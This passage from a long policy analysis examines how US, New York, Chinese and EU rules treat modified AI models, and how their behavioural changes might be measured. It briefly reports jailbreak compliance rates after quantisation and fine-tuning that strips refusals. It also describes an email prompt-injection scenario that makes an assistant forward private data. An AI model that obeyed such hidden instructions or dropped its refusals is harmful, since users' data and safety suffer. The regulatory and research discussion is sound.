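The original version treated some distilled models as frontier models, even if their own training took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to JD Supra, it covered any model distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the same figure. At $2 per processor-hour, $5 million pays for about 4.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a twentieth of the general threshold.

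The exception made sense because a student model can be more capable than its own training compute suggests. But regulators would have needed to know where the student's training data came from, which is harder to check than how much the developer spent on computing. The exception also wouldn't have covered students that are cheap to train. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens of a frontier model's output costs about $540 at the same price, not counting generating the text.

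The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amendments, drops the distillation rule. It adopts California's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer almost word for word, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) notes. A distilled model now counts as a frontier model only if it exceeds 10²⁶ operations under the ordinary rule, which does not mention the teacher model's compute.

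The table applies the Californian and New York definitions to the six changes, with the larger model as the starting point. The SB 1047 column follows the literal wording of the bill's list.

| Change | Derivative under SB 1047? | Operations the firm uses, against the 10²⁶ in SB 53 and RAISE |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | 0 |
| Document retrieval | Yes | 0 |
| Steering vector | Yes | 0, or 5 × 10¹⁷ if finding the vector counts |
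| Bias edit | Yes, unless it is fine-tuning | 0, or 5 × 10¹⁷ if finding the vector counts |
| LoRA adapter | Probably, while separate; perhaps not after merging | At most 3 × 10²⁰ |
| Full fine-tuning | Apparently not, because it is too cheap | 3 × 10²⁰ |

New York also gives frontier developers less time to report a critical safety incident, 72 hours compared with 15 days in California. Unlike California, it requires large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services and renew it at least every two years.

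A loosely worded sentence about these statements sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" in New York without a current disclosure. The law defines large frontier developers but doesn't define large frontier models. Read alone, the sentence could apply to a firm that only runs somebody else's model, but this is probably not what it means, because the rest of the section places the filing duty on large frontier developers. The new office can make rules and could clarify the point.

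### The federal bills of 2026

In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal law with four co-sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 23 July.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) resembles SB 53 but leaves out the words that protect small modifiers. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" using enough computing power to pass the threshold, but does not expressly require the entity to have used all of that power itself. Since the count again includes the original training run, a regulator could argue that the customer-service firm has trained a frontier model whose total exceeds 10²⁶ operations. It still seems more natural to read the bill as covering only entities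 that used that much power themselves, but Congress could remove the doubt by copying California's wording.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), every frontier developer, whatever its size, would have to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. The maximum civil penalty would be $1 million per violation per day. Only the heavier duties, such as yearly audits, would depend on a company's revenue and AI spending.

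A narrow reading also has a drawback. According to the summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a model, or use of it, if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal power could serve that purpose. Suppose a small company cheaply removes the safeguards from an open-weight frontier model. If only the company's own compute counts, it is not a frontier developer, and the Secretary apparently could not use this power against it. Counting the original compute as well would bring the company under the power, but it would also impose the ordinary reporting duties on the customer-service firm.

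A better solution would be for Congress to let the Secretary act against anyone who controls a dangerous frontier model, but require routine paperwork only from companies that did most of the training.

The bill also defines "substantial modification" in an unusual way, as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing a model weight and adding a new feature. A developer could therefore make a substantial modification without changing the model's parameters.

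This definition suits companies that decide what others can do with a model. If a developer began letting customers steer the activations of a frontier model it hosts, the option would resemble a fine-tuning service and might require a risk assessment before any customer used it. The definition works less well for judging what a customer then does. It also fits poorly with the bill's rule on counting compute, which includes "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Releasing weights is a substantial modification under the definition, but it involves no training.

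The Commerce Department would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for substantial modifications. The bill would let it raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it. If developers learned to produce the same abilities with much less compute, Congress would have to change the law to cover them. The bill would also override state laws on frontier safety, and the summary lists SB 53 and RAISE among them. The wording that now protects small modifiers in California could therefore lose its effect.

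Anthropic has circulated a rival draft bill. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that *Politico* published the leaked text on 16 October, and argues that it is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic then promised to revise it, so the leaked wording is a poor guide to how any eventual law would treat modified models.

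### Model weights as exports

Export law, by contrast, controls an item regardless of who made it. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, with exceptions for allied countries. The department announced in May that it was withdrawing the rule, days before exporters would have had to comply. The rule is still a useful example because it covered further training and distillation in unusual detail.

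The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) applied to the parameters of models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations. It defined parameters as "any value learned during training" and gave weights and biases as examples. A steering vector that a firm finds by optimisation would probably fit this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a vector that the firm computes by averaging activations, even after the firm writes that vector into a bias term.

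The count of operations included fine-tuning and any other later training. If a company fine-tuned a closed model that was already above the threshold, the new weights were above it too, however little training the company added. In an export rule, this cumulative count avoids SB 53's difficulty of determining whose compute matters, because the exporter needs a licence for the weights whoever did the training.

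Models with published weights were exempt, as were models derived from them with limited further training. The limit was either 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations (2 × 10²⁵ in the preamble) or a quarter of the compute needed to train a model as capable as the best one with published weights, whichever was higher. The limit would therefore have risen as open-weight models improved. For the larger model, it allowed at least 8 trillion tokens of further training, so all six of the firm's changes would have been exempt.

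The rule on synthetic data was stricter than anything in the European guidelines or the state laws. It applied if more than a tenth of a model's training operations used unpublished text from a single other model. The developer then had to count the compute used to generate that text. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add all the compute used to train that model.

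If the student with 8 billion parameters learned entirely from the unpublished output of a closed teacher trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, its total under the rule would have been more than 1.2 × 10²⁶, even though training the student itself takes 4.8 × 10²⁰. The developer would have needed a licence to export it unless another exemption applied. That might have been excessive for a student that learned only to sort customer complaints, since the count included the teacher's training regardless of what the student had learned from it.

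### Filing and registration in China

Chinese rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public, and training compute does not affect which services a firm must file. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities. People often call this "filing a model", although the legal duty applies to the service. The measures do not cover an assistant used only by a firm's own staff.

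Registration is a lighter procedure for a product that directly calls a model someone else has already filed, through a programming interface or by other means. The local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, handles registration. The model's developer has already gone through the fuller review, so the authorities can concentrate on the product.

If the customer-service firm offered its assistant to the Chinese public and the service fell under these procedures, the firm could probably register after adding a system prompt or document retrieval to a filed model. Registration is harder to justify after fine-tuning, because the review covered the original model's answers, not the new version's. The firm might then have to file for itself, even if it had trained only a small adapter.

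The rules are less clear about steering and the bias edit. A steered assistant still runs the filed model's weights, but the firm does more than call the model, and steering could change the answers as much as fine-tuning would. If registration depends on whether the authorities' review still describes the product, the firm should test the steered model and ask the local office before launch.

In China, whether the original model has been filed can matter more than how much a firm changes it. If nobody has filed the model, the firm cannot use the registration route even for an unmodified copy. A firm that adds one line of instructions to an unfiled foreign model may therefore face a heavier procedure than one that builds an elaborate retrieval system around a filed model.

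China also drafted export controls on AI technology in October 2026. If the final rules exempt published models, as the withdrawn American rule did, China will have to decide whether the exemption covers only the original weights or also the new weights a firm produces by fine-tuning a published Chinese model on private data. The American rule settled this with a numerical allowance for further training.

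## Measuring whether a modified model behaves like a new one

Compute and parameter counts are at best indirect evidence of how a modified model behaves. A regulator could instead give the original and modified models the same tests and compare the results. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways of doing this. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it represents their views rather than the Commission's. The Commission's own guidelines rely on the one-third compute rule.

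The study argues that there is no objective point at which a changed model becomes a different one. It mentions the Ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about whether a ship is still the same after its owners have replaced every part. If engineers rewrite the software that runs a model but the model behaves the same, there is little reason to call it new. The study therefore treats change in behaviour as one consideration, possibly among several. Its main example is a provider that develops a new version of its own model. The Commission's guidelines treat the new version as the same model however much it changes, so for now the study's method is more relevant to downstream modifiers.

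### Capability profiles

A capability profile gives a model a score for each of several broad abilities. Pacchiardi and colleagues take their profile from a companion study on which models are general-purpose, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). The profile covers four abilities: finding relevant information, understanding and expressing ideas, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

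The test questions come from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which collected 16,108 of them from existing benchmarks. An AI model follows written rubrics to rate how much of each ability a question demands, on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. The tested model's score for an ability is the level at which it gets half the questions right. If it answers 80% of questions correctly at reasoning level 3, 50% at level 4 and 20% at level 5, its reasoning score is 4. When scoring one ability, the method leaves out questions that demand more of another, so that trouble with a difficult text does not count as poor arithmetic.

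Pacchiardi and colleagues consider two ways to measure the distance between two profiles. The L1 distance adds up the differences in all four abilities, ignoring whether each is a gain or a loss. The maximum distance is the largest single difference.

| Change in the four scores | L1 distance | Maximum distance |
|---|---|---|
| One rises by 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All four rise by 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
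| All four fall by 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| One rises by 0.5 and another falls by 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

They prefer L1 because it adds up successive changes. Suppose one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and a second company raises its comprehension score by 0.5. The L1 distance from the original grows to 1.0, while the maximum distance stays at 0.5. A regulator using L1 could therefore catch a series of modest changes by unrelated companies, which the one-third compute rule can miss. But L1 also adds up measurement errors. If testing error shifts each score by 0.1, the L1 distance can reach 0.4 without any real change.

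Both distances count a loss of ability the same as a gain, although Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them. A regulator worried about dangerous abilities would probably want to count only the gains. Losses matter more to customers, who may have bought a product for what the original model could do.

A small distance between two models' profiles doesn't show that the models are the same. Burden and colleagues report average scores of 3.63 and 3.73 for Llama models with 90 billion and 405 billion parameters, and 3.68 for a model with 7 billion parameters distilled from DeepSeek's R1. Their scores for individual abilities may differ more than these averages do, but a profile mainly shows how able a model is.

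### Agreement on individual answers

Models with the same accuracy can be right about different questions. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models each answer 60% of questions correctly, the share both get right can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The second direct measure in the Joint Research Centre study therefore compares the models' answers question by question.

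It uses a formula called CAPA, which Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed to compare models on multiple-choice tests. Simply counting matching answers would make accurate models look similar, because they mostly choose the correct option. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if their mistakes are unrelated. CAPA corrects for this:

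CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For observed agreement, the software multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option, adds up the products for each question, and averages over all questions. Chance agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. If every question has n options, and p and q are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct one, then

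chance agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) / (n − 1).

Suppose both models are 80% accurate on four-option questions, so p and q are 0.8. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If observed agreement is 0.90, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and a negative score means they agree less often.

An unmodified model need not score 1 against itself under this formula, which is awkward for a regulator. Suppose a model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 evenly among the three wrong ones. Its observed agreement with itself is about 0.653, the same as the agreement expected by chance, so its CAPA is 0. A rule that classed any model scoring below 0.7 as new would class this one as new before anyone had changed it. The regulator could first score the original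 against itself as a baseline. It could also use a simpler version of CAPA that gives the chosen option a probability of 1, so that identical answers always score 1. But this version ignores how confident the models were, and Pacchiardi and colleagues report that it is less predictive.

Some evidence suggests that CAPA measures something useful. Goel and colleagues had nine AI models judge other models' answers, and each judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. However, these experiments compared different models and didn't test how well CAPA measures the effect of modifying one.

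The profile distance and CAPA can disagree. A modified model might give the same answers as before on all but the hardest questions, where it improves greatly. Its reasoning score would rise, but its agreement with the original would stay high. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider the choice between the two measures a value judgement, but they favour profiles because general-purpose models are supposed to handle a wide range of tasks and CAPA depends more on which questions the tester picks.

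A profile of the customer-service firm's model would probably show little change even if an adapter greatly improved its answers about the firm's products. That result makes sense for judging whether the firm has made a new general-purpose model. A customer who wants to know whether the assistant still gives the same advice would learn more from comparing its answers to typical questions.

### Substitutes for testing

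Since testing takes work, Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxy measures. These include the money spent or compute used, the amount and variety of training data, and the strength of the change, such as the number of parameters altered. Not every measure suits every technique. For quantisation, they list only the strength of the change, such as the number of bits per weight.

A proxy is useful only if it predicts the change in behaviour, and the study proposes experiments to test this. Researchers would choose one technique, vary its settings across several models, and measure how far each version's profile moved from the original's. If the settings predicted the distance well, a regulator could convert a limit on the distance into a limit on the settings. For example, they would quantise models such as GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B to 8, 6 and 4 bits and check whether the number of bits predicts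 the change. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest concentrating on popular techniques, such as fine-tuning with LoRA, distillation and quantisation.

They ran none of these experiments and set no threshold for any measure. They consider the threshold a policy choice and had no data on how many modified models each possible value would classify as new. Leaving that choice to policymakers is fair, but a regulator that adopted the method today would have to guess where to set the thresholds.

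Experiments since then suggest that simple proxies will work for some behaviours and fail for others. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with quantised copies. A 4-bit copy of a Llama model complied with 34.8% of jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0% for the original. In a different test, where Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, a 4-bit copy of one Qwen model produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

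The number of bits did not explain these results. Kaya made two copies of the Qwen model that both used 5.0 bits per weight, and only one of them shifted. Random weight changes of the same overall size as the rounding errors had effects that averaged close to zero, so the shifts depended on the particular pattern of those errors.

Precision may still be a reasonable proxy for how much ability a model loses. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that none of five quantised models lost more than 3.1 percentage points of accuracy. In experiments by Rababah and colleagues, a small Llama model scored 62.0% on school science questions at 4 bits and 54.2% at 2 bits. A regulator could perhaps assume that mild quantisation leaves abilities largely intact, but should not assume the same about refusals.

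Proxies for fine-tuning have a similar problem, because the same treatment affects some models more than others. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes training models to predict their own behaviour. The training also changed that behaviour, very little in a Gemma model and most in a Llama model. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) reports how rank-16 LoRA adapters affected scores on a wide range of benchmarks. Some scores rose and others fell, a pattern the paper calls "selective reorganisation", and smaller models had more trouble keeping their old abilities while gaining new ones. Researchers would therefore have to run the proposed experiments on many models and repeat them as new models appeared.

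### Which changes to test

A regulator first has to decide which changes to test. Pacchiardi and colleagues separate techniques that alter the model from techniques that operate around it. The table applies their scheme to the example firm.

| Change | Does it alter the model, according to the study? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | No | It is a form of prompting |
| Document retrieval | Presumably not | It resembles the tools and supporting software that the study excludes |
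| Steering vector | No | The study lists steering with sampling methods |
| Bias edit | Unclear | The study counts trained bias terms, but the firm does no training |
| LoRA adapter | Yes | It is fine-tuning |
| Full fine-tuning | Yes | It is fine-tuning |

Sampling methods, such as the temperature setting, are rules for choosing the next token from the model's predictions. Steering is quite different because it changes the computation that produces those predictions. The study classifies both prefix tuning and BitFit, which trains only a model's bias terms, as fine-tuning.

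A regulator can defensibly treat steering and BitFit differently if it defines the model as a stored object. BitFit changes the file of weights and steering does not, which an inspector can confirm by comparing files. Prefix tuning is harder to classify because it also leaves the original weights alone. It alters the model only if the trained numbers that accompany the weights are part of the model. But Sinii and colleagues also trained their steering vectors, and a firm can store such vectors in a file as it would a prefix. A regulator that counts prefixes as part of the model should therefore count trained steering vectors too.

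The study's classification is inconsistent if behaviour is the test. A constant steering vector can have exactly the same effect as an edited bias term, so the two versions would score the same on every behavioural measure. Yet the study would classify a model with trained bias terms as possibly new and an equivalent steered model as unmodified.

Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with good reason, because it only changes the model's input. The same reason applies to prompts and retrieved documents, but not to steering, which doesn't change the input. It would be more consistent to test any lasting change to the model's internal computation, whether the firm stores it in the weights or applies it with separate software. A regulator that looks only at stored weights should expect some firms to choose steering to avoid the test.

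### Noise, test choice and cost

Even an unmodified model doesn't always behave the same way twice. In *Exact on Paper* (Rane, 2026), restarting the software that ran a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters changed 24.56% of the generated texts, although the settings involved no deliberate randomness. Only 1.38% of answers changed between right and wrong. The texts differ because the computer groups requests differently from run to run, which slightly alters the rounding, and one changed token can change the rest of an answer.

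Storing the weights at 8 bits switched 3.38% of answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right, about twice the rate that Rane saw after reordering the requests. Accuracy hardly changed because the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. A regulator who checked only accuracy would have missed the change, and one who compared the text of the answers would have found large differences even between runs of the unmodified model.

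Rane built an automatic check that compares the effect of a change with the normal variation between runs. When the baseline was a single pair of runs, the check rejected a third run of the same unchanged model. Rane recommends using at least three baseline runs, or software that prevents the way the computer groups requests from affecting the arithmetic. That software removed all the random variation and made the model about 4% slower.

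Differences in the test setup can also look like changes in the model. Rababah and colleagues report that their small Llama model scored 74.1% on the science questions in its original form and 62.8% at 8 bits, but lost less than a point between 8 bits and 4. It would be strange for the mildest rounding to cause nearly all the loss. Kaya found that 8-bit copies assigned almost the same probabilities to text as the originals, so the first drop probably comes from a difference in how the team tested the original.

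The choice of test and evaluator matters most for safety. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that conclusions about the effects of fine-tuning could change with the safety benchmark and the evaluator. Some fine-tuned models gave incoherent answers, which automatic judges could not mark reliably. In Kaya's experiment, an AI judge found harmful content in 21.1% of one model's replies, while Kaya found it in 38.3%. In many of the disputed replies, the model had begun to comply when it reached the length limit.

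A profile takes only modest compute. If the example model writes 1,000 tokens for each of the 16,108 questions, the test takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly a twentieth of the compute for training the firm's LoRA adapter. Zhou and colleagues found that a smaller selection of the questions gave consistent results, so firms could also use that. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes using only 100 questions per benchmark to compare many fine-tuned models. Such short tests can reveal big changes, but at 80% accuracy, a plain score on 100 questions has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

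Uncertainty may burden firms more than the cost of computing. A firm can test a modified model only after making it, so it might pay for fine-tuning and then discover that it has become a provider. Pacchiardi and colleagues hoped developers might one day calculate in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, but they knew of no technique for this and doubted one would appear soon. For models that keep learning from their users, someone would have to repeat the tests regularly.

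### Abilities and tendencies

A capability is something a model can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A model may be able to explain how to make a weapon but nearly always refuse. Fine-tuning that removes the refusals changes the model's propensity a great deal, but may leave its capability profile almost the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's risk can change in this way and suggest adding propensities to the profile, but leave this to future work.

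This is a serious omission, because changes in conduct often have little to do with changes in ability. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changes in four kinds of misbehaviour after fine-tuning correlated only weakly with changes in ability, from −0.04 to −0.27. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a model that recommended urgent medical care in 29.0% of cases before fine-tuning and 10.8% after. A change like that could be dangerous even if the model knew as much medicine as before.

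Researchers have begun to measure propensities more systematically. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that accounts for the fact that more of a tendency is not always better. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the first and a reckless one takes the third, so only a model with a moderate attitude to risk chooses well. The method gives each question a range of suitable attitudes and estimates a model's attitude from which questions it gets right.

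The gain in predictive power was modest. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues scored their predictions on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding propensities to information about abilities usually improved the score by 0.02 or 0.03. In tests on six benchmarks not designed with propensities in mind, adding them improved the score by 0.019 for benchmarks that were new to the predictor and made no clear difference for the others.

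In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger set of tests, with questions on 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and the habit of answering without enough knowledge. The customer-service firm hopes to reduce something close to this last habit by making its model more cautious. The questions still need work. An AI model wrote each one with a suitable range in mind, and a second model checked them without seeing those ranges. The second model gave exactly the same range for only 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. Most of the propensities come from human psychology, so a regulator would also need direct tests of refusals and harmful conduct. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's collection proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks to identify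 models with systemic risk.

Better measures of propensity would make another problem worse, because they would also pick up changes caused by prompts. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push twelve models towards different levels of each propensity. The measured level correlated with the prompted level at 0.9 or higher for most combinations of model and propensity. If behaviour alone decided what counts as a new model, the firm could create one, and later restore the old one, by editing a sentence of its system prompt.

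A behavioural test therefore needs a separate rule about what belongs to the model, and Sun and colleagues point out that the AI Act doesn't supply one. Firms can exploit whatever rule a regulator chooses. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company might use prompts instead of fine-tuning so it could argue that it had made no substantial change, even if the effect was the same.

The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments for providers of general-purpose models, already uses a behavioural comparison for a narrower purpose. It has lighter requirements for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Their providers need not publish certain safety summaries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that they can avoid an independent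 evaluation, and that the comparison covers benchmark results and characteristics such as architecture. A regulator could similarly base the amount of new testing required for a modified model on how much its behaviour has changed, without having to decide whether the model is new.

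## Substantial modification in product safety and product liability law

Comparing the behaviour of two models can show how much they differ, but not whether the difference matters. Under product law, that depends on purpose and risk. The maker of a regulated product assesses its purpose and the harm it could do before selling it. A later change makes the product new if it takes the product outside that assessment, whether the change was a sentence in a prompt, an edited bias term or months of training.

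### The AI Act's rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act applies this idea to high-risk systems rather than to models. A system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers areas such as recruitment, education and credit scoring. AI in products that already need an outside safety check, such as many medical devices, can also be high-risk. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data governance, human oversight and accuracy.

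In the European Commission's online text, Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

A substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment under Article 43, even if its current user just keeps using it. If someone other than the provider made the change, that person becomes the provider under Article 25. The original provider is then no longer responsible for that particular system, but usually has to help the new provider.

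Article 25 also covers systems that were not originally high-risk, expressly including general-purpose AI systems such as chatbots built on large language models. Anyone who changes the intended purpose of such a system so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider.

The intended purpose is the use the provider has in mind, including its specific context and conditions. The instructions, technical documentation and sales material all help to define it, so a provider can widen its system's intended purpose through its advertising.

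For recruitment and most other uses in Annex III, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so it also decides how many future changes to describe. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls this a strategic choice. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but leaves customers freer to adapt the system without reassessing it.

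The Act has an exception for systems that continue to learn. Changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation are not substantial modifications. Recital 128 describes this learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". If a hiring system kept adjusting its bias terms during use, its provider would have to state beforehand what could change and within what limits. A warning in the manual that the system may improve over time would presumably not be enough.

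### The Blue Guide and the Cyber Resilience Act

The concept comes from the Union's rules for ordinary goods. As CERRE summarises the Blue Guide, a modified product counts as new on three conditions:

- The modification changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
- The nature of the hazard has changed, or the level of risk has increased.
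- Someone makes the modified product available or, where the rules cover this, puts it into service.

A workshop that fits a much more powerful motor to a saw may have made a new product, but replacing a worn motor with an identical one is a repair. The Blue Guide also treats software updates as maintenance if they do not affect compliance. The Guide is only guidance, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, puts a similar definition of substantial modification into law.

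The AI Act's definition leaves out the condition about risk. Suppose a provider corrects a hiring system that was unfair to older applicants. The correction improves the system's compliance, but a literal reading could still require a new assessment because the change affects compliance. The preamble is broader, since it refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a new operating system as an example. But it also ties the concept to established product law, which would support interpreting the definition as including the condition about risk. That interpretation would be sensible, because providers should not have to hesitate before correcting a biased system.

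Under the Blue Guide, a maker reassessing a modified product can keep old test results for anything the modification did not affect. This works well for a saw, where changing the motor does not affect the blade guard. It is harder to apply to a language model, since Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code also changed answers that had nothing to do with programming.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software, defines substantial modification in nearly the same way as the AI Act. The European Commission's final guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, announced in *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* (2026), is non-binding but includes 67 practical examples. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the guidance allows for the fact that companies update software constantly, and the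 test for an update is whether it opens new routes for attackers or makes new kinds of attack possible.

If the customer-service firm lets its assistant read and send email, an attacker could try to make the assistant forward private data by hiding instructions in a message. Adding email access could well be a substantial modification for security purposes, even though the model's weights stay the same. Editing a bias term to make the assistant sound more cautious probably would not be.

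Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a third party that substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties only for the affected part, unless the change affects the security of the whole product. The AI Act has no such limit, so the third party becomes the provider of the entire system.

### Four changes to a hiring system

CERRE's main example is a retailer that buys a high-risk system for screening job applications. The vendor has assessed the system for ranking candidates for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's human resources department then also uses it for promotions, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification, because the original assessment didn't cover the new purpose, data or functions. If the video feature inferred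 emotions, it could also be illegal, since the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists emotion recognition in workplaces as a banned practice.

CERRE then describes smaller changes to the same system and mostly leaves open whether they are substantial, though the Act's wording suggests some answers.

Suppose the retailer changes nothing in the system but uses it for all its vacancies, including those for managers. This goes beyond the context the vendor assessed, so the purpose has arguably changed. But the definition requires "a change to an AI system", and the retailer has only given the system different applications to read. The rule on changing a system's purpose does not clearly apply either, because it covers only systems that were not already high-risk. The retailer may therefore not have become a provider, though it would probably breach its separate duty to follow the vendor's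 instructions.

The retailer might also retrain the model every year on the latest twelve months of applications. The kind of data stays the same, but accuracy may change more for some groups of applicants than for others. Suppose the vendor's assessment allowed a difference of up to three percentage points between the shares of qualified men and qualified women that the system wrongly rejects. Retraining lowers the share for men from 11% to 7% but leaves the share for women at 13%. If there are equal numbers of qualified men and women, the overall error rate for qualified applicants falls from 12% to 10%, but the gap grows from two points to six. A provider that looked only at overall accuracy would call this an improvement, although the change probably affects compliance.

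If the vendor planned for retraining and set that limit, a result within the limit would not be a substantial modification, because the general definition excludes any change foreseen or planned in the assessment. The exception for learning systems may not apply, since a yearly job that staff start by hand is hardly automatic adaptation.

In another of CERRE's cases, the retailer uses the vendor's settings page to adjust the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The scoring weights are the importance given to things like experience and qualifications, not the model's parameters. The retailer doesn't change any code or training data. A vendor that offers a setting presumably expects customers to use it, but it may not have tested every value. If the vendor assessed cut-offs from 60 to 80 points and the settings page also accepts 30, a customer who chooses 30 could be making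 a substantial modification. The vendor could prevent this by blocking the values it has not assessed.

Finally, the vendor might replace the language model inside the system with a newer version that predicts quite differently. The vendor is already the provider, so nobody new takes on duties, but the system may need a new assessment. To avoid one, the vendor would have to show that it planned for the replacement in its original assessment, because replacing a model does not count as learning. If the model's developer had produced the newer version by further training, the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models would treat it as the same model, even though the hiring system could legally count as new.

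### Turning a chatbot into a recruiting tool

In another CERRE case, a company licenses a general chatbot system and writes software that sends it a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt requesting a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not trained any model and cannot see the model's weights, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given a general system a purpose listed in Annex III.

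Customer service is not a high-risk use, so none of the example firm's six changes has any effect under these rules, not even retraining all 70 billion weights. But the firm could accidentally become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system if a manager added a sentence to the system prompt telling the assistant to rank anyone who writes in asking for a job.

The rule is harder to apply when nobody sets out to build a recruiting tool. CERRE describes a company that gives all its employees a general assistant. Staff in human resources still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare applicants' skills and degrees. At a university, teachers use a similar assistant to draft exam questions and sample answers, then grade the students by hand. If the rule covers such uses, many ordinary employers and universities could become providers of high-risk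 systems.

The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk classification help only partly. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, they make the intended purpose decisive, and a system can be high-risk even if a person stays involved. The company therefore cannot avoid that classification by having its staff make the final ranking. It may have a better argument under the Act's exemption for systems that perform only a preparatory task, which seems to fit summarising CVs more easily than comparing candidates.

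The draft could also make the chatbot's original provider responsible. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if its provider presents it as broadly applicable without consistently excluding those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote them. A chatbot that its provider advertises for any office task might therefore be high-risk before any customer writes a prompt.

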